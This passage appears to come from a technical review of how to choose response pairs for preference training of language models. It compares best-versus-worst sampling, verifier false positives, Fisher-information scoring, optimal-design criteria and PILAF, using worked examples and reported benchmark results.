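Dong and colleagues had also trained a model that compares two responses directly. It judged reasoning more accurately than the reward model, scoring 94.7% against 86.4% on the reasoning part of a benchmark. They still chose the reward model because it needs only one evaluation per response, while ranking by pairs needs many more. A length penalty is also easy to subtract from a score.

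The final model had a length-controlled win rate of 31.3% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 22.5% for offline DPO and 10.2% for the supervised fine-tuned model. This was a strong result for an 8-billion-parameter model in 2024. But the comparison with offline DPO doesn't isolate the effect of the pairing rule, because the offline baseline trained for one epoch on Nectar, an existing preference dataset. The two runs differed in their prompts, the sources of their responses and preference labels, and the number of rounds. A fair test would have kept these fixed and compared best-versus-worst sampling with pairing two random samples.

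Dong and colleagues did vary the scorer while keeping the pairing rule, and the results changed a great deal:

| Scorer | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their reward model | 31.3 | 29.1 | 656 |
| Their reward model with a length penalty | 38.1 | 22.1 | 382 |
| UltraRM-13B | 20.7 | 24.3 | 745 |

With UltraRM-13B as the scorer, three rounds of online training did worse on AlpacaEval 2 than offline DPO. UltraRM-13B is more biased towards long answers than Dong and colleagues' own scorer. Among responses to the same prompt, its scores had an average correlation of 0.19 with length, against 0.06 for theirs. Choosing the best and worst of many samples enlarges the effect of this bias. If length rises in proportion to score, the best of eight responses is longer than the worst by an average of 0.54 standard deviations with UltraRM-13B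 and 0.17 with the other scorer. With only two samples, the differences would be 0.21 and 0.07.

### Does this choice keep the enhancer's guarantee?

Dong and colleagues say they choose both policies to maximise the difference between them, "measured by the uncertainty". They write that this "enjoys the same theoretical guarantee" as the main-agent-and-enhancer design. The claim is reasonable for the procedure they describe, but they ran a different procedure.

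The original proof would still hold if a developer could find the two policies with the greatest uncertainty relative to each other, within a set that contains both the main agent and the optimal policy. That pair's uncertainty would be at least as large as the optimal policy's uncertainty relative to the main agent.

Best-versus-worst sampling maximises the difference in *score*, which is a different quantity. Take again the case of M = diag(100, 4), with many past pairs that differed in length and few that differed in accuracy. Suppose the scorer gives length a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 0.5, and the choice is between two pairs:

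| The two responses differ by | Score gap | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units of length | 2.0 | √(4/100) = 0.2 |
| 1 unit of accuracy | 0.5 | √(1/4) = 0.5 |

Best-versus-worst sampling chooses the length pair because its score gap is larger, even though the accuracy pair is more uncertain. The method can also keep the scorer's mistake from being corrected. If the scorer wrongly gives accuracy no weight, responses that differ only in accuracy receive the same score. Best-versus-worst sampling then does not prioritise pairing an accurate response with an inaccurate one, though that comparison would reveal the error.

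When the reward is linear in the features, two responses can't have very different scores unless their features differ. Choosing pairs with a large score gap therefore avoids near-duplicates, which are the least useful pairs. This is an advantage over two random draws from a policy with little variety, but it isn't enough for the guarantee, which requires the search to reach the directions that matter for the optimal policy.

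The search is also much narrower than the theory requires, because both policies are reweighted versions of the current one and neither can make a response more than eight times as probable as it already is. The two policies may also be too far apart to satisfy the KL limit. With best-of-8 as the main agent, worst-of-8 as the enhancer and η = 0.1, the limit would require β · u to be at least 1.8, and the recipe has no step that checks this.

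Dong and colleagues justify discarding identical pairs by arguing that uncertainty in that direction must already be small. Discarding them is sensible, but this explanation fails in the stalling problem. There, the draws are identical even though the judge has never compared the two possible responses and uncertainty about them is at its maximum.

The iterative DPO baseline in *BEACON* (2025) pairs the best and worst of 16 samples and filters out a prompt if all 16 have the same score. This can remove responses that differ greatly in content but happen to get the same score, and a human's opinion of those could be valuable.

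### A scorer that selects and a scorer that labels

The scorer in the RLHF Workflow recipe both selects the pair and decides the winner. In Bai and colleagues' project, a preference model only selected responses. For part of the data, the language model wrote several candidates, most often 16, and the preference model picked the one it rated highest. Crowdworkers then compared the responses and chose the winner. Anthropic collected 52,000 helpfulness comparisons this way, in addition to 44,000 from a model without selection.

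When a person supplies the label, a scorer's mistake can result in a poorly chosen pair, but the label can correct the mistake. If the scorer overrates long answers, crowdworkers will see too many of them but can vote against them, and the next preference model can learn from those votes. Crowdworkers also make mistakes. Anthropic's researchers agreed with them only about 63% of the time, and crowdworkers often preferred answers with broken links.

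Human labels are probably most useful for comparing two good responses. Bai and colleagues found that their preference model was less accurate when both responses scored highly. Such responses tend to have similar scores, and the training data contained few very high-quality examples. When people compare two best-of-16 responses, they label cases where the scorer is least reliable, whereas best-versus-worst sampling favours cases where it is most confident.

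When the same scorer selects and labels the responses, the higher-scored response always wins, so the label adds no information beyond the scores and the comparison can't show that the scorer was wrong. More rounds can help the policy learn the scorer's preferences, but they don't reduce uncertainty about what people prefer. In this setting, the relevant exploration is finding responses that the scorer rates highly.

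If a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same spread, a larger n makes individual labels more reliable. The higher-scored of two samples is truly better 75% of the time, while the highest-scored of eight is truly better than the lowest-scored about 96% of the time. But for any n, error still accounts for half of the score gap on average, so the amount of error in the gap grows as the gap widens. If the errors have a common cause, such as a bias toward long answers, the policy learns that bias along with true quality.

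This may be one reason adding samples stops helping in practice. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that best-versus-worst pairs made Llama 3 8B Instruct worse as the number of samples per prompt rose from 5 to 200.

### Wider margins and fewer kinds of comparison

A scorer that never makes a mistake can still produce poor data if it keeps choosing the same sort of pair. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) assume that the scorer always identifies the best and worst responses correctly, and study what reward function a Bradley–Terry model learns from the resulting pairs.

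The simplest case pairs the best of n responses with a separate plain sample. The learned reward is the logarithm of the factor by which selection changes each response's probability. When individual responses are rare, this equals (n − 1) · log F plus a constant, where F is the share of responses that score lower. The ranking is correct, but the gaps between rewards depend on n and on rank. A response that beats 90% of the others gets a reward 0.6 higher than the median response when n is 2 and 4.1 higher when n is 8, whatever the true difference in quality.

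Real best-versus-worst data is different because the winner is truly better in every pair. A model can always reduce its loss by widening the gaps, so no finite reward function minimizes it. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the model's outputs are bounded, then as n grows, the learned margins approach those of a simpler case where the best and worst responses come from separate sets of samples.

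Wide margins help because they make small estimation errors less likely to reverse the order of two responses. Pukdee and colleagues prove that margins grow in proportion to n. The drawback is lower *connectivity*, which measures how well the training comparisons constrain the reward differences that matter in later use. When connectivity is low, two reward functions can agree on nearly all the training pairs and still disagree on the pairs the developer cares about.

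An example with five equally likely responses, ranked from A (best) to E (worst), illustrates the loss of connectivity. With two samples, each of the ten possible pairs makes up 10% of the comparisons after identical pairs are dropped. With eight samples, best-versus-worst selection compares A with E 68% of the time and C with D only about once in 1,500 attempts. With 16 samples, it compares A with E 94% of the time. The resulting data provides strong evidence that A is better than E but almost none about the order of C and D, unless the model can infer that order from features they share with the other responses.

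In Pukdee and colleagues' theory, connectivity can shrink exponentially with n, while margins grow only linearly. The error term in their accuracy bound is proportional to 1/(n² × connectivity) and falls as labels accumulate. Wider margins can be worth the lost variety when there are few labels. But with many labels, the model would have learned the easy comparisons anyway, and it lacks only the ones that selection left out.

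Their synthetic experiment showed this reversal. Larger n gave higher accuracy when there were few labels, but from 8,192 labels onwards n = 2 did at least as well. At 131,072 labels, n = 2 was up to ten percentage points more accurate than n = 8.

The reversal did not appear with real text. Pukdee and colleagues generated responses to UltraFeedback prompts with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and trained a linear reward model on its frozen features. The reward model was as accurate with 2,048 pairs at n = 16 as with 8,192 pairs at n = 2, so the larger n needed a quarter of the labels but twice as many generated responses (32,768 instead of 16,384). When labels were few, pairing the best response with the worst worked better than pairing it with a random other response, but the difference disappeared when labels were plentiful.

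Pukdee and colleagues advise a large n when labels are scarce and a small n when generation is the bottleneck. This advice depends on the best response being easy to find. They say finding it takes log₂ n pairwise comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. Finding the best of eight responses takes seven comparisons, and finding both the best and the worst takes ten. A person who makes ten comparisons has produced ten labels, and keeping only the final pair would discard most of them. A large n therefore makes sense if people can pick the best option at a glance, as they sometimes can with images, or if an automatic scorer selects the pair and a person labels only that pair.

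The analysis also suggests a more specific use for checkpoint mixing. The margin between two responses grows faster with n when more of the samples fall between them in quality. In a test on safety data, adding low-scoring responses to the pool improved the reward model, while adding high-scoring ones made it clearly worse. Sampling from a weaker checkpoint could therefore help a developer who wants the reward model to distinguish harmful answers from mediocre ones. Pukdee and colleagues measured reward model accuracy but did not train policies on the reward models, so the effect on a finished language model is still uncertain.

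### Larger n can find more of the verifier's mistakes

In mathematics, the scorer is often a *verifier*, a program that checks whether a solution's final answer is right. It can pass a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mining or Synthesis?* that a larger n brings more of these false positives into the training data.

Their argument concerns problems that enter the data only because n is large. A pair needs one solution that passes and one that fails, so a problem that the model passes once in 16 attempts will usually produce no pair when n is 2. If the verifier wrongly passes 5% of incorrect solutions, about 5% of the passing solutions are false positives on a problem with a 50% pass rate. On harder problems, that share rises to 37% at a pass rate of one in eight and 79% at one in 16.

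Rao and colleagues asked human experts to check solutions that the verifier had passed:

| Attempts needed to get both a pass and a fail | False positives according to human experts |
|---|---|
| 2 | 28% |
| 3–4 | 35% |
| 5–8 | 49% |

The trend supports the argument, although the rate is already high in the easiest group. Two language models that judged the same solutions found far fewer false positives, at most 24.4% in the hardest group, so an automatic check could easily miss the problem.

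The effect on trained models was much weaker. Rao and colleagues ran iterative DPO on three models, pairing a solution that passed with a random one that failed. They also tested their own method, PACE, which uses two or three generations per problem. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9 | 55.2 | 54.6 |
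| DPO, n = 2 | 21.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| DPO, n = 4 | 21.1 | 57.5 | 56.5 |
| DPO, n = 8 | 20.6 | 57.3 | 56.9 |
| DPO, n = 16 | 20.7 | 57.8 | 56.9 |
| PACE | 22.2 | 57.5 | 57.6 |

Going from two samples to 16 lowered accuracy by one point on Llama, raised it by about one point on the smaller Qwen model and made almost no difference on the larger one. Several of these differences are about as large as the variation between runs. It is clearer that the extra samples helped little for the time they took, since 16 samples took about five times as long to process as two on the Llama and smaller Qwen models.

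Larger n also increased the number of training pairs, from about 5,200 to 16,200 on Llama. When Rao and colleagues fixed the number of pairs at 5,000, accuracy was 21.3% for n = 2 and n = 4 and 21.4% for n = 8 and n = 16. These figures are essentially flat, though they describe them as a decline at high n. If false positives were seriously reducing accuracy, the effect should have been visible here.

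In another test, Rao and colleagues deliberately made the verifier worse by replacing 20% of the reference answers with 0, and measured how often the model found a solution that matched a false answer. The rate was 4.3% with two samples and 28.1% with 16. Extra attempts alone can explain the increase. If each attempt matches a false answer about 2.2% of the time, at least one of 16 does so about 30% of the time.

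However, the model trained with 16 samples had a final accuracy of 19.1% in this test, compared with 12.7% for the one trained with two. It had learned more false answers, but it also had about four times as many training pairs. Under ordinary conditions, Xiong, Shi and colleagues found that raising the number of samples, n, from 6 to 12 increased the share of problems with a usable pair from 60% to 83% and MATH accuracy from 49.2% to 51.2%. At n = 30, the share was 92.5%, but MATH accuracy was no higher. They also removed some solutions in which the model had ignored an error in its code and still given the right answer.

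Rao and colleagues also raise the concern that learning from rare solutions forces the policy to move further. The measured KL divergence from the reference model more than doubled, from 0.0031 at n = 2 to 0.0071 at n = 16, but both values are tiny, and the experiment does not show that a shift of this size does harm.

PACE has the model correct a failed solution instead of searching for a rare successful one. The model tries each problem twice, and if one solution is right and the other wrong, they form an ordinary pair. If both are wrong, the model receives one of its failed solutions and the correct answer, and writes a corrected version. PACE then removes the final answer and checks whether the model can recover it from the reasoning alone. If it can, the corrected version becomes the preferred response and the failed solution becomes the rejected one.

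The corrected solution is an exploring response that the policy might almost never produce unaided, and producing it takes one extra generation. It usually stays close to the failed attempt, so the two responses differ mainly in the mistake, whereas best-versus-worst sampling selects for the widest possible gap between responses. On Llama, hiding the failed attempt from the model during correction reduced average accuracy from 22.2% to 18.0%, and skipping the final check reduced it to 21.0%. But the method needs a known correct answer for every problem, and most chat training prompts don't have one.

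## How is the information in a pair measured, and which pairs does it favour?

The *Fisher information* of a comparison measures how strongly the probability of its outcome depends on the quantity being estimated. The more Fisher information the comparisons carry in total, the more precise the estimate can be.

### The information in one label

Let z be the reward gap between two responses, and let a be 1 if the first response wins and 0 if it loses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-likelihood of the label is

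a · log σ(z) + (1 − a) · log(1 − σ(z))

Its derivative with respect to z is a − σ(z), the difference between the outcome and its predicted probability. This difference averages zero at the true gap, and its variance is the Fisher information:

s(z) = σ(z) · (1 − σ(z))

The information in one label, s(z), is also the slope of the logistic curve at z. After N labels on the same pair, the estimated gap has a standard deviation of about 1/√(N · s(z)). With 100 labels, that is 0.2 for two equally good responses and 0.75 for responses 4 units apart, so labels give little information about the gap when one response almost always wins.

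If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the information a pair gives about the weights is the matrix s(z) · ΔΔᵀ, where Δ is again the feature difference. A good pair therefore has a large difference in features but a small difference in reward. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares a pair with a large difference in reward to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, where we learn little about either player's strength from the result. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) derives the same product for DPO, with the gradient of the policy's implied reward in place of fixed features.

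Xiong and colleagues' tally M omits the slope. Their proof accounts for this by assuming the smallest possible slope, γ, throughout, so the guarantee still holds. But in their uncertainty formula, a saturated comparison counts as much as an even one.

### Slope times variance

Fisher information describes a label without regard to what the developer already knows. Suppose past data leave the reward gap with a variance of v. One more label raises the precision, 1/v, by the slope s, so the variance falls to v/(1 + s·v). If the uncertainty is roughly normal, the label provides ½ · log(1 + s·v) nats of information about the gap. Ranking pairs by this quantity gives the same order as ranking them by a simpler score:

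score = slope at the estimated gap × variance of the gap

For example, three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, might have estimated rewards of 1, 0.5 and −3. The developer knows the rewards of A and C well, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for each, but B's reward has a standard deviation of 1.5. The errors are independent, so the variance of the gap between two rewards is the sum of their variances.

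| Pair | Estimated gap | Slope | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.5 | 0.235 | 2.29 | 0.54 |
| B–C | 3.5 | 0.028 | 2.29 | 0.065 |
| A–C | 4.0 | 0.018 | 0.08 | 0.001 |

A–B pairs an exploiting response with an exploring one. A looks best, but B has a 37% chance of being better, and the judge's choice between them is hard to predict. B–C has the same variance but is close to saturated. A–C pairs the best response with the worst, and the developer already expects A to win about 98% of the time. A–C's score is almost 400 times lower than A–B's.

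The score is approximate because it uses the slope at a single estimated gap, even when that estimate could be wrong by several units. *LLM-Assisted Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) averages the information over all plausible gaps, though it selects comparisons for a different kind of optimisation problem and uses a slightly different curve. Averaging the same way here changes the scores to 0.39, 0.12 and 0.001, so the order stays the same.

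Shen and colleagues tested a version of this idea for whole batches. Their *D-optimal* rule weights each pair's ΔΔᵀ by its estimated slope, sums these over each batch, and selects the batch whose sum has the largest determinant. This shrinks the volume of uncertainty about the weights. They took the features from the last hidden layer of the reward model and used a stronger reward model instead of human labellers.

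Across three language models and two datasets, D-optimal selection produced more accurate and more stable reward models than the alternatives. One alternative picked the pairs with the largest estimated reward gap, much as best-versus-worst sampling does. Another picked the pairs whose predicted outcome was closest to even, which accounts for the slope but not the features. The evaluation measured how well each reward model ranked 500 responses per prompt and how good its top choice was, but didn't include training a policy on the reward model.

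### Learning the reward and learning the optimal policy

Now suppose the developer knows B well and C poorly, so the standard deviations are 0.2 for A, 0.2 for B and 1.5 for C. The score for A–B falls to 0.019, while B–C scores 0.065 and A–C scores 0.040. The highest-scoring pair now includes C, the response that looks worst.

If the reference model writes all three responses equally often and β is 1, the optimal policy under the current reward estimates writes A 62% of the time, B 37% and C 1%. A more accurate estimate of C's reward would improve the reward model but hardly change the optimal policy.

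Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, start from an exact expression for what a wrong policy costs:

J(π⋆) − J(π) = β · KL(π ‖ π⋆)

When each response has its own reward and the errors are small, the right side is approximately

1/(2β) · Σ π⋆(i) · π⋆(j) · (error in the gap between i and j)²

with the sum over all pairs of responses. An error in a gap is expensive only if the optimal policy often writes both responses. In the example, the product π⋆(i) · π⋆(j) is 0.23 for A–B, 0.007 for A–C and 0.004 for B–C, so an error in the gap between A and B costs 33 times as much as an equal error in the gap between A and C.

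The two kinds of information can differ greatly for the same pair. The pair B–C scores 0.065 in both versions of the example, with the same slope and variance. By the small-error formula, one B–C label lowers the expected shortfall in J by about 0.016 when B is the uncertain response, but by only 0.0008 when C is.

In the second version, B–C is still the most useful comparison for the policy, because the developer has little left to learn about A and B. If the standard deviations of A and B rise from 0.2 to 0.35, B–C still has the higher score, 0.068 against 0.058, but a label on A–B reduces the policy's expected shortfall nearly twice as much as one on B–C. *LLM-Assisted Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* makes a similar point about rules that consider only the label's information content or only the variance of the gap. The paper scores a comparison by how much its label would reduce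 uncertainty about a chosen set of quantities.

However, the small-error formula gives too little weight to large errors in the reward estimates. If C's true reward were two standard deviations above its estimate, the optimal policy would produce C 19% of the time instead of 1%. Without the approximation, the expected loss is about 0.22 from uncertainty about B and 0.02 from uncertainty about C, a ratio of 11 rather than the formula's 21. Ignoring responses that look bad is therefore reasonable only when the estimates are fairly reliable.

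### A criterion weighted by the optimal policy

Han and colleagues extend the argument from one label to a whole dataset. They call the share of labels that each candidate pair receives a *design*, and judge a design by two matrices:

- **Σ** is the average of ggᵀ over the labelled pairs, where g is the gradient of the DPO reward gap. For a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in the features, up to a normalising constant, g is β times the feature difference. Σ is large in directions that the design compares often.
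- **I** is the Fisher information of the optimal policy. In the linear case, it is the covariance of the features among that policy's own responses, so it is large in directions where those responses vary.

The best design minimises the trace tr(I Σ⁺), where Σ⁺ is the inverse of Σ restricted to the directions that comparisons can determine. Neglecting a direction increases the trace a lot if that direction matters to the optimal policy, and much less if it barely affects the policy.

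Theorem 1 says that after n labels, with high probability, the shortfall of the DPO policy is at most a constant times tr(I Σ⁺)/n. It also gives a lower bound of the same form, with a different constant, for any method that learns from the same comparisons. The proof has three steps:

1. The shortfall is β times a KL divergence, which near the optimum behaves like the squared error in the policy's parameters, weighted by I.
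2. The curvature of the DPO loss is at least a constant times Σ, and the random noise in its gradient has a covariance of at most Σ/(4n). The covariance of the parameter error is therefore at most about Σ⁺/n, and weighting it by I gives the trace.
3. For the lower bound, the true parameters come from a prior distribution. The van Trees inequality, a Bayesian relative of the Cramér–Rao bound, then limits how accurately any method can estimate them from n comparisons.

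The two bounds match in their dependence on n and on the trace, but their constants can differ greatly. Σ doesn't include the logistic slope, so the proof replaces every slope with either ¼ or the smallest possible slope, which differ by a factor of 14 if reward gaps reach 4. Another constant is at least d²·e⁴ᴸ, where d is the number of candidate responses per prompt and the policy's logits lie between −L and L. With eight candidates and L = 2, it is about 190,000. The theorem is a good reason to prefer a smaller trace, but it doesn't guarantee that a design with half the trace of another will produce the better policy.

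In the three-response example, the criterion gives 79% of the labels to A–B, 11% to A–C and 10% to B–C. Judged by the trace, an equal split would need 46% more labels to reach the same shortfall. With the actual slopes included, the two splits need the same number. Each comparison with C carries about a tenth as much information as one between A and B, so C needs a larger share of the labels than a criterion without slopes gives it. Leaving out the slopes matters much less when all the candidates have similar rewards.

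### Choosing pairs before any labels exist

The ideal design depends on the optimal policy, which the developer doesn't know. Han and colleagues substitute the reference model, since it is the only policy available before labelling. They prove (Theorem 2) that the trace of this *plug-in design* is within a constant factor of the smallest possible. The factor depends on how far the optimal policy is from the reference model, so the guarantee weakens when β is small and training moves the policy far.

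Choosing every pair in advance suits companies that send comparisons to annotators in large batches, but the design can't change as labels come in. In the example, the reference model writes A, B and C equally often, so the plug-in design gives all three pairs equal shares. Only labels can show that C is bad. The candidates come from the reference model, so the design can't select a response that this model never wrote, such as the one-in-268,000 response in the stalling problem. In an iterative loop, a developer could recompute the design each round with the latest policy, but Han and colleagues study only the first round.

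Their synthetic experiments compared the plug-in design with the ideal one, a uniform choice of pairs, and a heuristic that picks responses in proportion to their probability under the reference model. In the simplest setting, where each response had its own reward, the plug-in design was almost as good as the ideal one, and the uniform choice needed more labels. The heuristic performed worst and barely improved with a larger budget.

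The criterion explains why the heuristic fails. If a design compares every response with one common response, the best share of labels for a response with probability p is proportional to √(p(1 − p)). A response with probability 1% should get a fifth as many labels as one with probability 50%, but a proportional rule gives it far fewer. The plug-in design's success is less surprising because the simulated rewards were close together, which keeps every slope near ¼ and the optimal policy near the reference model.

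The next experiment used GPT-2-large, fine-tuned on film reviews from IMDb, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Han and colleagues tested two kinds of selection at a budget of 175 labels:

- **Which prompts to label.** They generated two responses to each of 1,000 prompts and selected 175 of the resulting pairs. The baseline took the first 175.
- **Which responses to compare.** They generated eight responses to each of 175 prompts and selected one of the 28 possible pairs for each prompt. The baseline compared the first two responses.

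The design gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence in both tests, which were repeated 30 and 80 times respectively. The second test is more relevant here because its baseline is passive sampling from the reference model. Its result suggests that choosing among extra responses can make each label more useful, at least with a small budget and a simple reward.

For the last experiment, they selected from 160,800 existing comparisons in Anthropic's dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. With budgets of 50% and 60% of the pool, choosing comparisons with the design beat taking the first ones in the dataset at three sampling temperatures. GPT-4.1 judged 500 responses at each temperature against the dataset's preferred responses. Each prompt came with a fixed pair of responses, so this experiment tested which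 prompts to label, not which responses to pair.

The language-model experiments show that the design improves on an arbitrary selection. They do not show whether it improves on the heuristics that developers commonly use, because none of these baselines is best-versus-worst sampling or a rule that uses an estimate of reward uncertainty.

### PILAF and the missing slope

PILAF, short for Policy-Interpolated Learning for Aligned Feedback, changes how the model generates the two responses. It starts from the reward that DPO attributes to the current policy π, which is r̂ = β log(π/π₀), and builds two policies around π:

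π⁺ ∝ π · exp(r̂) = π^(1+β) / π₀^β

π⁻ ∝ π · exp(−r̂) = π^(1−β) · π₀^β

π⁺ moves further from the reference model in the direction that training has already taken, and π⁻ moves part of the way back. For about half the prompts, both responses come from π. For the rest, one comes from π⁺ and the other from π⁻.

Feng and colleagues designed this mixture to cancel the logistic slope. If two responses have an implied reward gap of z, drawing one from π⁺ and the other from π⁻ multiplies the pair's probability by eᶻ or e⁻ᶻ, depending on which response comes from which policy. Adding the draws from π itself and averaging over the two orders gives a factor proportional to

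2 + eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ = 1/s(z)

Compared with passive sampling, PILAF therefore increases each pair's sampling probability by a factor inversely proportional to the slope of the logistic curve at the pair's gap. This factor is 14 times as large for a gap of 4 as for no gap.

The reason for doing this lies in two gradients. The gradient of J averages the following product over pairs drawn from π:

(true gap − implied gap) × (difference in the gradients of r̂)

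The DPO gradient has the same form, except that the first factor is σ(true gap) − σ(implied gap). When the two gaps are close, this factor is approximately their difference times the slope of σ, which is small when the gap is wide. Under passive sampling, DPO therefore gives too little weight to errors on wide-gap pairs. PILAF draws those pairs more often, which cancels the slope, so a DPO step points in the direction in which J rises fastest.

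Theorem 4.1 states this result with an error term that grows with the square of the difference between the true and implied gaps. The bound on the error contains the factor 0.1 · (1 + e²ᴿ), where R bounds the size of the rewards. This factor is 5.6 at R = 2 and about 2,200 at R = 5, so the gradients are reliably aligned only when the implied reward is already nearly right.

PILAF also has a statistical guarantee that applies when the current policy is optimal. Its information matrix is then proportional to I, so each direction receives labels in proportion to its effect on J. After many labels, the shortfall depends mainly on the ratio of parameters to labels. Allocating labels this way equalises the loss across directions but doesn't minimise the total loss, although Feng and colleagues call the method optimal.

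The three-response example shows the difference. The values in the table come from the small-error formula with the actual slopes, assuming that the estimated rewards are true and the current policy is already optimal. The table omits pairs of identical responses.

| How the labels are split | A–B | A–C | B–C | Labels needed, relative to the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible split | 62% | 0% | 38% | 1.0 |
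| PILAF | 64% | 26% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Equal shares, as in the plug-in design | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.3 |
| Trace criterion with the optimum known | 79% | 11% | 10% | 1.3 |
| Mostly the best with the worst | 10% | 80% | 10% | 3.6 |
| Passive sampling | 95% | 3% | 2% | 4.6 |

PILAF comes close to the best split without solving an optimisation problem. Passive sampling does badly because the policy very rarely generates C. Each unit of error in C's reward does little harm, but the error stays very large if C gets almost no labels.

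The best split compares C only with B, whose reward is closer to C's than A's is, and the many A–B labels connect all three. PILAF gives a quarter of its labels to A–C because it corrects the average direction of the gradient without accounting for how much each label adds to existing knowledge. The best split assumes a long series of labels that starts with no prior knowledge. If the developer already knows A and C well, as in the first version of the example, the next label should still go to A–B.

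### How PILAF performed

In the practical version, Feng and colleagues fix the chance of using π⁺ and π⁻ at one half, because nobody can compute the two distributions' normalising constants for a language model. The correct chance depends on how widely r̂ varies among the policy's responses. If r̂ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the chance should be 73%, so the practical version would draw too few pairs with a wide gap in r̂.

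They also build the two policies token by token. The logits for π⁺ are (1 + β) times the current model's logits minus β times the reference model's, and π⁻ reverses the sign of β. Sampling from either policy requires running both models, so generation takes on average 1.5 times as much compute as passive sampling.

The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, β = 0.1 and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. A reward model labelled the pairs using the Bradley–Terry formula. The three baselines were passive sampling, best-versus-worst of eight responses, and XPO's pairing of the current policy with the reference model. The best-versus-worst baseline used DPO's implied reward to select each pair, but the label still came from the reward model.

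In the iterative setting, all methods started from the same policy after one round and trained for a second. In the online setting, the model generated and labelled new pairs at every training step. Another online run started from a policy that had overfitted to a fixed dataset. The table shows the final value of J, where higher is better:

| Pairing | Iterative | Online | Online, overfitted start |
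|---|---|---|---|
| Passive sampling | −13.68 | −7.11 | −7.93 |
| Best versus worst of eight | −13.37 | −6.77 | −7.28 |
| Current policy with reference model | −12.80 | −8.07 | −7.82 |
| PILAF | −12.30 | −6.42 | −6.19 |

(For the reference-model pairing in the online setting, the paper prints −8.96, but its own figures for reward and KL divergence give −8.07. The ranking is the same either way.)

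PILAF finished first in all three settings. In the iterative setting, it reached the baselines' final reward with about 40% less training. Most of its lead over passive sampling in the first two settings came from staying closer to the reference model. In the online setting, the two methods ended with nearly the same reward, −4.88 for PILAF and −4.96 for passive sampling, but PILAF's KL divergence was 15.4 nats and passive sampling's was 21.5. Feng and colleagues report one result per method, without a measure of variation between runs. Their judge also follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, which suits PILAF because the method is derived from that formula.

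Best-versus-worst sampling did better here than its information score would suggest, with a higher J than passive sampling in every setting. In the online setting, it followed nearly the same curve of reward against KL divergence as PILAF but was less far along it when training ended. It also needed eight generated responses per label, compared with the equivalent of three for PILAF.

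## How does each pairing change the preference data and the policy learned from it?

A pair's information score describes one label at one moment. Over many rounds, the pairing rule also determines which responses the judge compares, and the policy trained on those labels generates part of the next batch.

Suppose three responses to a prompt, A, B and C, have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the reference model generates them 10%, 30% and 60% of the time. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy generates A 66% of the time, B 27% and C 7%. The table shows the share of each pair in the first round, when the current policy is still the reference model, and after the current policy reaches the optimum. The last column excludes pairs of identical responses.

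| Pairing | A–B | A–C | B–C | Identical | Exploiting response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two draws from the current policy | 6% → 35% | 12% → 10% | 36% → 4% | 46% → 51% | 50% → 50% |
| Current policy with reference model | 6% → 22% | 12% → 40% | 36% → 18% | 46% → 19% | 50% → 77% |
| Main agent with enhancer | 30% → 23% | 60% → 43% | 0% → 20% | 10% → 14% | 17% → 79% |
| Best with worst of eight | 0.1% → 51% | 57% → 45% | 41% → 0.02% | 2% → 4% | 82% → 80% |
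| Current policy with a uniformly random alternative | 20% → 46% | 35% → 37% | 45% → 17% | 0% → 0% | 35% → 68% |

(In the enhancer row, each response has its own feature, the enhancer has no KL limit, and the later figures are long-run averages. In the best-versus-worst row, the exploiting response is the best of eight.)

Passive sampling begins by comparing mostly B with C and ends by comparing mostly A with B. At both stages, about half its pairs contain two identical responses, and a smaller β makes that share much larger. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy writes A almost every time, so 99.97% of passive pairs would be identical. This is harmless if the policy has settled on the right response, but if it has settled on the wrong one, almost no label will show the mistake. Pairing with the reference model still produces a usable comparison 90% of the time at β = 0.1.

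The enhancer starts by writing A, the response that the main agent writes least often, so the main agent loses 83% of the first comparisons. If the developer replaces the opponent in stages, as in SE-POPO, the results start close to the reference-model row and move towards the passive-sampling row as the opponent catches up with the policy. By the end, the average reward gap between different responses is 1.2 for passive sampling, 1.4 with a random alternative and 1.5 for the other three rules.

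Any two of the three pairs are enough to link all the responses. Best-versus-worst sampling almost never compares A with B in the first round, but it compares both with C, so subtracting the B-C gap from the A-C gap gives the gap between A and B. With longer lists of responses, these chains of comparisons become long and weak, which is the loss of connectivity under best-of-n selection. If the reference model generated A only once in 268,000 samples, only the enhancer and the random alternative, among the rules in the table, would reach it quickly.

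### When the pairing changes only the speed

With unlimited labels, DPO reaches the same policy under all five rules if the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, the policy class contains the optimum and the comparisons link every response. The formula in Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, makes the reason clear. DPO chooses the policy that minimises

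Σ n(i, j) · KL(true win probability of i over j ‖ win probability the policy implies)

where n(i, j) counts the comparisons between i and j. The optimal policy implies the right probability for every pair, so every term is zero. Changing the counts only changes the weights on those zeros.

The result fails if a response never appears in the data. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that the DPO loss does not determine the policy outside the responses in the data. If the judge compares only A with B, the loss fixes their odds at about 71 to 29 but does not constrain how often the policy writes C. A policy that never writes C can have the same loss as one that writes it 90% of the time.

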